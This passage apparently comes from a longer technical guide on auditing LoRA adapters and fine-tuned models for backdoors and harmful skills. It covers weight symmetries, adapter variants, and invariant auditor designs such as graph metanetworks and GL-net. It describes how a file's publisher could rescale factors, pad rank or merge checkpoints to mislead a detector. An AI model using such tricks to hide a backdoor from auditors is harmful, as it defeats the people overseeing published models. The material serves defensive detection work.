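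The exception is an adapter with spare rank. Rescaling a SwiGLU channel, for example, changes one row of W_up and one column of W_down, and each change has rank 1. An adapter that covers both matrices can include the rescaling by using one unit of rank in each. Swapping two channels uses one unit of rank in each of the gate, up and down matrices, so a rank-16 adapter has room for at most 16 swaps. These changes alter ΔW itself, so they remain when an auditor reads the product instead of the factors. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce them exactly, but someone preparing a file could add them deliberately.

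### Merged checkpoints

The limit on rank disappears when someone adds ΔW to W₀ and publishes the sum as a full model, known as a merged checkpoint. All the symmetries of the full network then apply again, and subtracting W₀ no longer isolates the update.

Suppose that the publisher doubles a value matrix and halves the matching output matrix. The model behaves as before, but subtracting the base now gives

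2(W_V + ΔV) − W_V = W_V + 2ΔV,

½(W_O + ΔO) − W_O = −½W_O + ½ΔO.

If ΔV is a hundredth of the size of W_V, the apparent update to the value matrix is about a hundred times too large. It is also no longer low-rank, and it consists almost entirely of the base model's weights.

The auditor can fix this by aligning the checkpoint to the base before subtracting. This means finding the symmetry transformation that brings the checkpoint closest to the base and applying it to every matrix involved. In this example, halving the value matrix and doubling the output matrix recovers both updates exactly. Researchers already align whole models in a similar way, by reordering their neurons, before averaging them.

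With a general invertible matrix S between values and outputs, the fit is only approximate because the update disturbs it. The fitting rule then determines how the remaining difference is split between ΔV and ΔO. Using the product of the output and value matrices avoids this problem because S cancels. Rounding also adds a small error, so the difference isn't exactly low-rank even after a perfect alignment. Han and colleagues list merged adapters among the cases their method doesn't yet handle.

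### Rank, scale and adapter variants

Some redundancies lie outside GL(r) even for a plain adapter. Appending a column of zeros to B and an arbitrary row to A raises the stored rank by one but leaves ΔW unchanged, because the zeros cancel the new row. Repeating this 16 times turns a rank-16 file into a rank-32 file in which half of A is arbitrary. No G relates the two files, because their factors have different shapes. The nonzero singular values of the product are the same, so an auditor that reads a fixed number of singular values, filling any gaps with zeros, gets the same input from both files.

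An auditor also has to handle adapters trained at different ranks. Putterman and colleagues trained classifiers on rank-4 adapters and tested them on ranks from 1 to 32. The classifiers that used products of the factors mostly kept their accuracy, except at rank 1, while one that used only singular values did less well.

The scale is easier to overlook because it usually sits in a separate configuration file. The full update is

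ΔW = sBA, with s = α/r,

where α is a constant chosen before training. Doubling α and halving B preserves the function, but an auditor that multiplies only the stored factors sees an update half the size. Padding a file from rank 16 to rank 32 also halves s, so α has to double to compensate. A variant called rsLoRA uses α/√r instead. At rank 16 this makes the update four times as large for the same α and the same factors, and a single setting in the configuration file controls which formula applies.

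Other variants change what the auditor should compute. In the table, s is the scale, B₀ and A₀ are the factors at the start of training, and q(W₀) is a compressed copy of the base.

| Variant | Change relative to the published W₀ |
|---|---|
| LoRA | sBA, with s = α/r |
| rsLoRA | sBA, with s = α/√r |
| AdaLoRA | sP·diag(λ)·Q |
| DoRA | W₀ + sBA with its column lengths reset, minus W₀ |
| PiSSA | s(BA − B₀A₀) |
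| QLoRA | q(W₀) − W₀ + sBA |

AdaLoRA stores two matrices, P and Q, and a vector λ of component strengths. A penalty during training keeps the columns of P and the rows of Q nearly perpendicular, so an ordinary AdaLoRA file resembles a singular value decomposition. But nothing enforces this when someone loads the file. Replacing P with P·diag(λ)·G, λ with ones and Q with G⁻¹Q gives the same update for any invertible G. AdaLoRA also switches off components by setting their strengths to zero, which leaves the matching parts of P and Q arbitrary, just as padding does. It is therefore safest to multiply out all three.

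DoRA adds the low-rank update to W₀ and then sets the length of each column to a learned value. The factors B and A keep their full GL(r) symmetry. Putterman and colleagues point out that the learned lengths generally can't change without affecting the function, so they suggest giving them to the classifier as an extra input. But resetting the lengths creates another redundancy, because multiplying one column of W₀ + sBA by a positive number no longer has any effect. With one unit of spare rank, BA can make that change, so even the product BA isn't safe to read here, unlike the final adapted matrix.

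PiSSA initializes its low-rank factors from the largest components of W₀ and subtracts those components from the frozen base. As Putterman and colleagues say, it has the same symmetries as LoRA. They also say it needs no special handling, but its stored product is relative to the reduced base, so even before training it contains the largest part of the original matrix. An auditor comparing PiSSA and LoRA files first has to subtract the starting product from PiSSA's stored product, which can double the rank.

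QLoRA trains ordinary factors on top of a base compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The GL(r) symmetry still applies unchanged, but the same adapter computes a slightly different function on the uncompressed base. Li and colleagues note that the compression error generally has full rank, so no low-rank adapter can cancel it completely. Merging the adapter into the base and compressing the result again adds a new error. The auditor therefore needs to know which version of the base the adapter will run on.

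Some adapters don't have the GL(r) symmetry. KronA, for example, combines two small matrices with a Kronecker product, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a copy of the other. Its only continuous symmetry is multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by it.

### Updates linked through an attention head

The GL(r) symmetry acts on each adapted matrix separately, but an attention head uses its value and output matrices only through their product. Consider a head of width 1 with a value weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. An adapter adds 1 to the value weight and subtracts 1 from the output weight, so the product changes from 2 × 3 = 6 to 3 × 2 = 6. The adapter has no effect, but an auditor that examines the two updates separately sees two sizeable changes.

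The same happens in wider heads when

ΔV = (S − I)W_V and ΔO = W_O(S⁻¹ − I),

where I is the identity matrix. A rank-r adapter can store both updates if S − I has rank r or less. It must adapt both matrices, though. The language-model adapters in *Learning on LoRAs* changed only the key and value matrices, so neither had its partner available to compensate.

Developers should therefore also check the auditor on how the adapter changes each head's product:

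(W_O + ΔO)(W_V + ΔV) − W_OW_V = W_OΔV + ΔOW_V + ΔOΔV.

This change has rank at most 2r, so it is still compact. Computing it requires the base weights, which an auditor that reads only the adapter file wouldn't otherwise need. Queries and keys are linked in the same way, but in models with RoPE the check has to use the products for different token distances.

### The balance that training leaves between the factors

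All the pairs in an orbit give the same model, but training doesn't pick among them at random. The usual starting point sets B to zero and fills A with small random numbers, so that ΔW starts at zero. Let M be the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW, and take s = 1. Gradient descent with step size η changes the factors by

δB = −ηMAᵀ, δA = −ηBᵀM.

A doesn't change while B is zero. After that, if the steps are very small, BᵀB and AAᵀ both change by the same amount, −η(AMᵀB + BᵀMAᵀ), so their difference, BᵀB − AAᵀ, keeps its initial value of −A₀A₀ᵀ.

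Li and colleagues calculate that, under the default settings of Hugging Face's adapter library, A₀A₀ᵀ is on average one third of the identity matrix. At rank 16, the squared norm of A would then exceed that of B by about 5.3 throughout training, whatever the training data.

Most people train adapters with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately, and the difference then drifts. The two factors still tend to change by unequal amounts. In *LoRA Done RITE*, Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) observed that one factor's norm changed a lot while the other's barely moved. They attribute this to optimisers whose steps depend on the factorisation. Multiplying one factor by c and dividing the other by c multiplies the two main terms in gradient descent's next change to ΔW by c² and 1/c². The relative size of the factors at the start therefore affects training.

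Other training methods leave other patterns. A pair of factors is *balanced* if BᵀB = AAᵀ, and *ODELoRA* (2026) shows that every rank-r matrix has a balanced factorisation. In the worked example, both balanced factors are diag(√3, √2). Their squared norms add up to 10, the smallest possible total for that product, compared with 15 for the original pair. To speed up training, *Balanced LoRA* (Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2026) rebalances the factors after every step without changing their product, so its adapters always end up balanced. LoRA-GA starts with balanced factors but doesn't keep them balanced.

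The relative size of B and A therefore depends partly on the software and settings used in training. Suppose a developer made the clean adapters with ordinary LoRA and the backdoored ones with a rebalancing method. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by the ratio of the factors' norms, without detecting anything about backdoors. Anyone could then change its output by rescaling the factors.

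High accuracy from raw factors is hard to interpret. Han and colleagues predicted the test scores of language-model adapters trained with many different settings. Predictions from three types of network that read the raw factors had correlations of 0.72, 0.89 and 0.92 with the true scores, compared with 0.99 for the researchers' own method. The raw factors were informative, but training settings affect both an adapter's score and the size of its factors, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. When the researchers applied random G matrices, their method's predictions stayed nearly constant, but those of a version without the canonical form changed sharply.

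Balancing the factors before the auditor reads them would remove the difference in size but not the whole symmetry. If B and A are balanced, so are BR and RᵀA for any rotation R. At rank 16, balancing removes 136 of the symmetry's 256 dimensions and leaves 120.

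## Deciding which symmetries the auditor should ignore

An auditor should ignore a symmetry when files in the same orbit always have the same correct label. If two files in an orbit could have different correct labels, an auditor that ignores the symmetry will give both the same verdict and must be wrong about at least one of them.

Whether the auditor should ignore a symmetry has to be decided separately for each one. Suppose the label is the sum of a network's squared weights. The ReLU neuron (3, 1, 2) from the first example contributes 14, and its rescaled equivalent (6, 2, 1) contributes 41. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum. An auditor that predicts this label should therefore ignore neuron order but not neuron scale. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) distinguishes labels that depend only on the function,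 such as a model's accuracy, from labels that also depend on the weights that implement it. Its examples of the second kind are the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss.

Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on the function it computes. The same is true of a harmful skill, if having the skill means showing it when prompted. But two models that behave identically today can differ in whether a hundred steps of fine-tuning would bring a skill back. A developer should therefore define the label precisely before choosing any invariances.

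The rule can discard useful evidence. If most backdoored adapters on a hub came from one toolkit, the balance it left between B and A would help find them. But anyone can change that balance, and a detector that relied on it would also flag harmless adapters made with the same toolkit. It seems better to report such evidence as a separate score about the file's origin than to include it in the verdict on backdoors.

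### Labels about how the file was made

LoRA+ is a variant of LoRA that trains B with a higher learning rate than A. Li and colleagues, who credit the Adam case to Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, show that it can produce exactly the same model as ordinary LoRA. Suppose that B's learning rate is 16 times A's, training uses Adam, and B starts at zero. Then ΔW at every step is the same as in an ordinary LoRA run with α 16 times as large, assuming the same data order and no weight decay, gradient clipping or stabilising constant in Adam. An auditor therefore can't tell from ΔW which method the developer used, but can tell from the files, because the LoRA+ file has a B 16 times as large and an α one sixteenth the size.

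Plain gradient descent leaves a more detailed record. The previous section showed that BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant when the steps are very small, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the same law for multilayer networks in which the factors enter only through their product. With separate learning rates η_B and η_A, Li and colleagues show that the constant quantity is

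BᵀB/η_B − AAᵀ/η_A.

If B starts at zero, adding up the diagonal entries gives

η_A/η_B = (‖A‖² − ‖A₀‖²)/‖B‖²,

where ‖A‖² is the squared norm of A and A₀ is its starting value. At rank 16, the default start has a squared norm of about 5.33. If a finished adapter has ‖A‖² = 5.83 and ‖B‖² = 8, the ratio is 0.5/8, so B's learning rate was 16 times A's. An auditor that read only ΔW could not recover this number.

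The calculation fails for Adam and momentum, and larger steps make the constant drift. Anyone can also falsify the record afterwards by rescaling the factors. Labels about a file's history are therefore most useful for studying files whose publishers have no reason to disguise that history.

### Labels about further training

An optimizer preserves a symmetry if two weight files related by it stay related after every training step. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent and AdamW, preserves the rescaling symmetry of paired transformer matrices when both models use the same learning rate.

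A model with two weights shows why. Let its output be ab and its loss (ab)²/2, and compare the starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which both give an output of 1. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the outputs become

0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.8991.

The same step is tiny compared with 10 but large compared with 0.1, so the two models no longer compute the same function.

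The effect can be large in language models. In one of the paper's experiments, checkpoints of a 123.8-million-parameter model were taken from seven training runs, their paired matrices were rescaled, and the optimizer was reset. This changed validation loss by less than 0.000074. After another 5,000 training steps, the rescaled models had an average perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the untouched ones. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) Rebalancing the pairs when training resumed, and regularly after that, brought the average back to 20.85. The rescaling was deliberate and grew stronger with depth, but ordinary training also produces some imbalance. In the public model Pythia 410M, the sizes of the query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in the deeper layers.

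For LoRA, Castin and colleagues calculate how the choice of factors affects the curvature of the loss. Consider the simple problem of fitting BA to a target matrix of rank r, when both sides of the matrix are larger than r. At a perfect fit, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature is

(σ₁(A)² + σ₁(B)²) / min(σᵣ(A)², σᵣ(B)²),

where σ₁ and σᵣ are the largest and smallest singular values of each factor. A smaller ratio allows gradient descent to converge faster. Take the earlier factors B = diag(1, 2) and A = diag(3, 1), padded with zeros to fit a larger matrix. The ratio is (9 + 4)/1 = 13. Balanced factors with the same product have a ratio of only 3. An auditor that reads ΔW can't predict this difference.

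Which symmetries the auditor should ignore depends on the optimizer that will be used for further training. Li and colleagues prove that, within GL(r), Adam respects only reorderings and sign flips of the r components. At rank 16 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ of these, but they are discrete, so they cover none of the symmetry's 256 dimensions. Gradient descent also respects rotations, which account for 120 of those dimensions. Yen and colleagues designed LoRA-RITE to give the same ΔW from any equivalent pair of factors, so it respects all of GL(r). An auditor predicting the result of further training could therefore read the product alone if the optimizer is LoRA-RITE, but would need the factors if it is Adam.

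### Labels about quantization

Quantization saves memory by storing each number as one of a few evenly spaced levels. The largest number usually sets the spacing, so one outlier can make the levels too coarse for the other numbers. If the levels run from −7 to 7 times the step, the pair (7, 0.4) has a step of 1 and rounds to (7, 0), an error of 0.4. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives about (4.67, 5.23), which has a step of about 0.75 and rounds to (4.49, 5.23), an error of about 0.18. The two errors can be compared directly because rotation preserves length.

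Bento and Seabra looked for rotations that reduce such errors in real models. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that also learned rotations but kept them from affecting how the weights trained. The table gives the perplexity of each model before and after rounding its weights to 4 bits.

| Model | Rotations | Unquantized | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | No | 9.56 | 27.69 |
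| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Yes | 9.56 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | No | 4.08 | 13.22 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Yes | 4.08 | 5.45 |

These figures come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. They overstate what someone could achieve by rewriting a weight file, because only the rotations between values and outputs fit entirely into the weights, while the feed-forward rotations need an extra multiplication whenever the model runs. Still, the experiment shows that models with the same unquantized perplexity can behave very differently after compression.

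Even reordering neurons can matter when a network is quantized, because many quantization schemes give each block of, say, 128 neighbouring weights its own step size. An outlier makes its block's step larger, so moving it to another block changes which weights are rounded coarsely.

If a backdoor might appear only after quantization, the developer can quantize the model first and audit the result. The label then describes how the quantized model behaves now. This is harder for further training, because the auditor rarely knows what data or settings the next user will choose.

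### Can removing LoRA's symmetries lose information?

In the workshop paper *Symmetries in Weight Space Learning*, Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025) show that the importance of redundant weights depends on the function being predicted. They conclude that a developer should not always remove symmetries such as LoRA's, because doing so may leave a family of predictors no longer universal. A family is universal for a set of labels if it can approximate every label in the set as closely as desired.

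This is compatible with the auditors in the previous section, which read ΔW and ignore the factors, once we specify which labels an auditor should predict. Suppose the labels include every continuous function of B and A. One of these is the squared norm of B, which quadruples when someone doubles B and halves A, while ΔW stays the same. No predictor that reads only ΔW can approximate it, so removing the symmetry loses universality.

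For a plain LoRA adapter on a fixed base, ΔW determines the adapted model's function. If the set contains only labels that depend on that function, such as whether the model has a backdoor, removing the symmetry discards no information the auditor needs.

Dayan and colleagues prove a similar result for neuron reordering in ordinary feed-forward networks. Auditors built to ignore neuron order are universal for labels that depend only on the function the network computes. For other labels that reordering leaves unchanged, they are universal if no two neurons in a layer share a bias, but can fail otherwise. Trained networks with biases almost always meet this condition, although someone preparing a file could deliberately give two neurons in a layer the same bias. The theorem doesn't cover rescaling or GL(r).

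Universality also doesn't limit how many examples a predictor needs. The factors contain everything that ΔW contains, yet the plain network that Putterman and colleagues tested learned from the products but not from the factors. A developer who also wants to know how an adapter was trained can use a second model that takes the factors as input, and keep giving the backdoor auditor only ΔW.

### Ignoring too much

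An auditor can also ignore changes that aren't symmetries. The most common example is an auditor that reads only the singular values of ΔW. These are attractive because they don't depend on how the update is factored, but they also stay the same when ΔW is replaced by −ΔW, which isn't a symmetry.

A hypothetical model complies with a dangerous request only when an internal score is positive. The base model's score is −1, so it refuses. An update that adds 3 raises the score to 2, and the model complies, while the opposite update lowers it to −4, and the model refuses more firmly. Both updates have the same singular value, 3.

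Singular values also don't show which direction each value belongs to. The updates diag(3, 2) and diag(2, 3) both have singular values 3 and 2, but they change the first coordinate by different amounts. If compliance requires a push of more than 2.5 in that coordinate, only diag(3, 2) produces it.

PΔWQ has the same singular values as ΔW for any rotations P and Q. The base model is fixed, so most of these rotations change what the adapted model does. Removing the GL(16) symmetry still leaves a rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 130,816 dimensions, whereas an auditor who reads only the singular values keeps 16 numbers.

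If a harmful and a harmless update have the same singular values, any detector that uses only those values gives them the same score, no matter how much data it was trained on. Such a detector can still do well on a benchmark if the procedure that created the backdoors also produced unusual singular values. Singular values can also indicate something about a file's history, such as the size of the training set, but they don't determine whether an update is harmful.

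Orthogonal fine-tuning is an extreme case. It multiplies a weight matrix W₀ by a rotation R instead of adding a low-rank update. Li and colleagues note that W₀R has exactly the same singular values as W₀, however many times this is repeated. An auditor that reads only the singular values of the fine-tuned matrix therefore gets the same input whether the fine-tuning taught the model something harmful or nothing at all. Subtracting the base weights first helps, because W₀R − W₀ generally has nonzero singular values, but these still omit the directions of the change. The singular values of W₀ are preserved when R is an exact rotation, and some common software only approximates one.

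The auditor can avoid this problem by keeping each singular value's input and output directions, as Han and colleagues do. It should ignore a sign flip applied to both directions, because that leaves the update unchanged. But flipping only one reverses that singular value's contribution to the update, so an auditor that ignored each direction's sign independently would again fail to distinguish ΔW from −ΔW.

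An auditor makes the same kind of mistake by comparing attention heads only by their query–key products in a model with rotary position encoding, or by ignoring the order of the rows of ΔW.

Testing an auditor on function-preserving changes won't reveal that it ignores too much, because such an auditor has a disagreement rate of zero, just as a perfect one does. A developer can look for the error by negating some updates, running both versions of each model, and checking whether the auditor's verdicts match each version's behaviour.

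### Choosing for a particular label

| Label | Symmetries to ignore | Differences to keep | Mistake from ignoring too little | Mistake from ignoring too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor or harmful skill in an adapter on a known base | All of GL(r); linked changes that cancel inside an attention head | Sign and directions of ΔW; which neuron each row affects | Rescaling the factors changes the verdict | A harmful and a harmless update get the same verdict |
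| Backdoor or harmful skill in a full model | Every known function-preserving symmetry | Changes that only resemble symmetries, such as a general G between queries and keys with rotary encoding | Reordering or rescaling neurons changes the verdict | Heads that attend to different tokens look identical |
| Result of further training with Adam | Neuron order; order and signs of LoRA components | Relative scale of paired matrices; other changes in GL(r) | The forecast changes with an arbitrary ordering | A file that trains well and one that trains badly get the same forecast |
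| Behaviour after quantization | Reorderings that keep each block of numbers together | Rotations and rescalings that change the rounding | The forecast changes although the rounded model is equivalent | The auditor misses damage or a backdoor that appears after rounding |
| Optimizer or learning rates used for an adapter | Order and signs of LoRA components | Relative size of B and A | The auditor learns patterns from a random ordering | The evidence is gone before the auditor reads the file |
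| Behaviour after averaging adapters factor by factor | The same G applied to every adapter in the merge | A different G for each adapter | The verdict changes although the merged model doesn't | Two merges that behave differently get the same verdict |

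## Building the invariance into the auditor's architecture

A developer can design an auditor so that it ignores a symmetry whatever it learns in training. The usual recipe is a stack of equivariant layers followed by one invariant stage. Let w be a weight file, g a member of the symmetry group, φ₁ and φ₂ the equivariant layers, and ψ the invariant stage. Then

ψ(φ₂(φ₁(gw))) = ψ(φ₂(gφ₁(w))) = ψ(gφ₂(φ₁(w))) = ψ(φ₂(φ₁(w))).

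Each layer passes g along and the last stage removes it, so every file in the orbit gets the same verdict, apart from rounding. Because this doesn't depend on the auditor's trained parameters, it holds even for kinds of model that were missing from the training set. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an untrained auditor with random parameters is just as invariant.

The layers before the last need not be strictly equivariant. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) calls a layer quasi-equivariant if φ(gw) = g′φ(w) for some g′ in the group, which may differ from g and depend on w. An invariant last stage gives the same output for g′φ(w) as for φ(w). The last stage must be strictly invariant, because otherwise two equivalent files could get different verdicts.

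Their layers have the form α(w)β(w), where β is an ordinary equivariant layer and α chooses a group element. The paper reports considerably better benchmark results from adding α, but the algebra suggests that a yes-or-no auditor gains nothing from layers of exactly this form. Later equivariant layers pass α(w) along like any other group element, and the invariant stage removes it, so the auditor computes the same function as it would with the β layers alone. Any gain on such a task presumably comes from a departure from this exact structure.

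### A graph network over neurons

DWSNets, an early design from 2023, uses linear layers that respect neuron reordering. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, point out that an auditor of this kind works for only one width and depth. Graph metanetworks, which followed in 2023 and 2024, avoid this limit by treating the audited model as a graph. Each neuron is a node whose starting features come from its bias, and each weight is an edge. In every round, neuron i updates its feature vector hᵢ by

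hᵢ ← U(hᵢ, Σⱼ M(Wᵢⱼ, hⱼ), Σₖ M′(Wₖᵢ, hₖ)),

where j runs over the neurons in the previous layer and k over those in the next. All neurons share the same small trained networks U, M and M′. After a few rounds, the auditor applies another trained function to each neuron's features, adds up the results and turns the total into a verdict.

One rule computes every neuron's feature vector, so reordering a layer's neurons only reorders the vectors and leaves their sum unchanged. The formula works for any number of neurons, so the same auditor can process networks of many sizes.

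The model's input and output neurons need labels, though. In an image classifier, each output neuron stands for a particular class, so swapping two of them changes the function. An auditor without these labels could not distinguish the original classifier from the swapped one.

Rescaling requires more care. In a single ReLU neuron, multiplying the incoming weight by the outgoing weight cancels the scale factor, and the same idea works inside a graph network. If neuron i has scale factor cᵢ, rescaling multiplies the weight Wᵢⱼ from j to i by cᵢ/cⱼ. If the features hⱼ of neuron j are multiplied by cⱼ, the message Wᵢⱼhⱼ is therefore multiplied by cᵢ, which is how the features of neuron i should scale. A positive scale factor changes a feature vector's length but not its direction, so a nonlinear update can preserve this scaling by multiplying the vector by a number that depends only on its direction.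 The final stage can also use only the directions, so that its output doesn't change under rescaling.

ScaleGMN (2024) extended graph metanetworks to respect scaling as well as reordering. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues, 2025) uses it to fine-tune models in a single step. The output must be equivariant for this task because it is itself a set of weights.

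### What these designs can express

Dayan and colleagues prove that the main permutation-equivariant designs, including DWSNets and graph metanetworks, have the same expressive power on ordinary feed-forward networks. If one design can approximate a judgement, so can the others. The only exception is an attention-based design, which matches the others whenever no two neurons in a layer share a bias. A developer can therefore choose among these designs by how much compute they need and how easy they are to train. The theorem doesn't cover ScaleGMN or other scale-equivariant designs.

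The proof also explains why ignoring neuron order doesn't prevent an auditor from recognising a backdoor. With suitable parameters, such an auditor can reproduce the audited model's output at any chosen input. If two models give different outputs for even one input, some auditor of this kind can therefore tell them apart.

But the theorem only guarantees that suitable parameters exist. For a backdoor, the input that separates the two models contains the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. An auditor trained on labelled examples therefore has to rely on some other sign of the backdoor in the weights, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find one.

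A graph network can fail to predict labels that depend on more than the function a network computes. Dayan and colleagues construct two networks that a graph network can't tell apart, although their second-layer weight matrices have different ranks. All the weights are 0 or 1. The ambiguity requires repeated values, which heavy quantization makes more likely. If a file stores biases in 4 bits, some neurons in any layer of more than 16 must share a bias.

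### Extending the graph to transformers

Wolanowsky and colleagues built a graph for a complete language model. Extra edges without weights link nodes that must move together, such as the same residual-stream coordinate in successive layers. An extra node for each attention head keeps that head's coordinates together. Earlier graphs allowed coordinates to move between heads, which changes the function the model computes.

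The graph comes in two versions. GMT-GL puts the entries of each head's query–key and value–output products on its edges, so no invertible change inside a head affects the verdict. This makes the graph much larger. With a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and heads of width 128, each product has 16.8 million entries, 16 times as many as the two matrices it replaces. GMT-P keeps the original matrices and is invariant only to reorderings within a head.

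To compare the designs, the researchers trained 4,000 transformers with 3 to 5 million parameters each, then fine-tuned half of them by changing a random subset of each model's matrices. The auditor's task was to identify the fine-tuned models.

| Auditor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network on flattened weights | 50.0% | 0.624 |
| Earlier graph metanetwork | 83.7% | 0.936 |
| GMT-P | 84.8% | 0.950 |
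| GMT-GL | 86.1% | 0.956 |

Most of the improvement came from using a graph at all, and the exact treatment of attention added little. In another test, GMT-P and GMT-GL did equally well at estimating the mixture of three text collections on which a model had trained. GMT-P can also make predictions about individual weights, because each weight has its own edge. It identified which weights fine-tuning had changed, with an F1 score of 0.952, compared with 0.904 for the earlier graph.

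These tests used models whose weights hadn't been changed after training, so they don't show what would happen if someone applied a general invertible matrix inside each head. GMT-GL would give the same verdict by construction, but GMT-P might not.

To audit Llama-style models, a developer would also have to redesign the graph to handle rotary position encoding, SwiGLU blocks and sign flips in the residual stream. Size is another obstacle, because a graph with one edge per weight would have 8 billion edges for an 8-billion-parameter model. Wolanowsky and colleagues expect much larger models to need specially designed graph methods.

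### Transfer to wider networks

An auditor that accepts networks of any width may still judge them incorrectly. Earlier graph metanetworks had only modest success on networks slightly wider than those in their training sets. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a kind of function-preserving change that the usual symmetries don't include because it changes the number of neurons.

The neuron (3, 1, 2) can be split into two neurons, both (3, 1, 1), which together still contribute 2·ReLU(3x + 1). But a graph network that adds up features over all neurons now counts this neuron twice. Ma and colleagues fix this by multiplying each weight by the number of neurons feeding into its layer, averaging messages instead of adding them, and averaging the final features within each layer. The auditor's output then stays the same when every neuron in a layer is copied the same number of times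 and its outgoing weights are split equally among the copies.

The outgoing weights could also be 1.5 and 0.5, since only their sum matters. To handle uneven splits, Ma and colleagues designed the auditor to use the weights only in matrix multiplication. The version that passes messages only in the model's forward direction then gives the same output for every such split, but the version that also passes messages backward does so for only some of them.

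The researchers trained auditors on networks of one small width and tested them on separately trained, wider networks. The auditors had to recognise which image a small network encoded and predict the accuracy of small image classifiers. The matrix-multiplication version kept nearly the same score at up to 42 times the training width, provided that the audited networks used μP. This recipe adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that networks of different widths train similarly. With PyTorch's default settings, the changes still helped, but performance fell as the networks got wider.

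An auditor for a public hub can't choose how publishers train their models, so the weaker result is probably more relevant. The study leaves open whether the results transfer to deeper networks.

### GL-net, an auditor for adapters

An auditor of LoRA adapters should ignore the symmetry that replaces (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A). Putterman and colleagues designed GL-net to do this. GL-net has up to three kinds of stage.

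**Linear layers.** GL-net multiplies B on the left by a trained matrix Φ and A on the right by a trained matrix Ψ. These multiplications act on the outer dimensions of the factors, while G acts on the inner one, so they don't interfere:

Φ(BG) = (ΦB)G and (G⁻¹A)Ψ = G⁻¹(AΨ).

Putterman and colleagues prove that no other linear layer is equivariant. To see why, suppose a linear layer maps a row b of B to bM for some r-by-r matrix M. Equivariance requires bGM = bMG for every b and every invertible G, so M must commute with all invertible matrices, and only multiples of the identity do. Each output row is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of B, and those weights make up Φ.

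The layer can't mix A into B either. If someone doubles B and halves A, the layer's output for B should double, but any contribution from A would halve. Other adapted matrices can't contribute because each has its own independent G. GL-net therefore can't combine evidence from different matrices until its final stage.

This restriction saves many parameters. An unrestricted linear layer that reduced a 4,096 × 16 factor to 32 × 16 would need about 33.6 million coefficients, while Φ has 131,072. Neither Φ nor Ψ depends on the rank, so GL-net can process adapters of different ranks.

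**Gates.** Applying ReLU to every entry would break the symmetry. For example, G = −I flips all the signs in both factors, but ReLU(−b) is not −ReLU(b). GL-net instead multiplies each row of B by a number computed from the sum of the corresponding row of BA, and each column of A by a number computed from the sum of the corresponding column of BA. These sums don't depend on G. The researchers often used a gate that keeps a row or column if the corresponding sum is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. But one linear layer was frequently enough, and they often left the gates out.

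In its final stage, GL-net multiplies the two reduced factors for each adapted matrix, which removes G, and passes all the products to an ordinary neural network. Without gates, each product is ΦBAΨ = ΦΔWΨ. If each reduced factor has an outer dimension of 32, the product is a 32 × 32 summary of a matrix that might have 16.8 million entries.

The factors from the earlier LoRA example show the cancellation. Take

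B = [1 0; 0 2], A = [3 0; 0 1], Φ = [1 1], Ψ = [1; −1].

The reduced factors are ΦB = [1 2] and AΨ = [3; −1], and their product is 3 − 2 = 1. With G = [1 1; 0 1], they become [1 3] and [4; −1], and their product is still 4 − 3 = 1. Replacing ΔW with −ΔW gives −1, so GL-net can distinguish these two updates even though they have the same singular values.

### The guarantees and their conditions

Putterman and colleagues compared GL-net with four simpler readers, each of which feeds a different input to an ordinary neural network:

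- The plain reader takes the flattened factors.
- The aligned reader first rotates each pair of factors to match a fixed template pair as closely as possible.
- The singular-value reader takes only the singular values of ΔW.
- The full-product reader takes every entry of ΔW.

GL-net, the singular-value reader and the full-product reader are invariant to all of GL(r). The aligned reader isn't invariant to rescaling, but it is invariant to rotations, except on a negligible set of factors for which the best rotation isn't unique. The plain reader isn't invariant to rotations or rescaling.

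The universality theorem covers every reader except the one that uses singular values. Each reader it covers can approximate any continuous GL(r)-invariant function arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of full-rank factors. Even the plain reader can represent an invariant judgement, but it has to learn the invariance from examples.

For GL-net, the proof sets Φ and Ψ to the identity, so the final stage receives all of ΔW. The proof doesn't cover the reduced version used in practice. If Φ has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, it maps at least 4,064 independent output directions to zero. An update confined to those directions has ΦB = 0, so GL-net gives the same output as it would for no update. Training should make Φ preserve directions that were useful on the training set, but a new kind of backdoor might use others.

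The full-rank condition matters less, because GL-net's output depends only on BA. Padding an adapter to a higher rank means the theorem no longer covers it, but the output doesn't change.

### The Learning on LoRAs experiments

The researchers tested the five readers on three collections of adapters:

- **CelebA:** the 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters mentioned earlier, each of rank 4 and fine-tuned on 21 pictures of one celebrity. The learning rate, number of steps and other settings varied at random.
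- **Imagenette:** 2,046 adapters of rank 32 for the same image generator, two for every possible selection from ten classes of object. Each adapter trained on one picture from each selected class.
- **Qwen2:** 2,000 adapters of rank 4 for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on science questions from a random selection of sources.

In the table, the CLIP score measures how well generated images match their prompts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions.

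| Task | Plain | Aligned | Singular values | Full product | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
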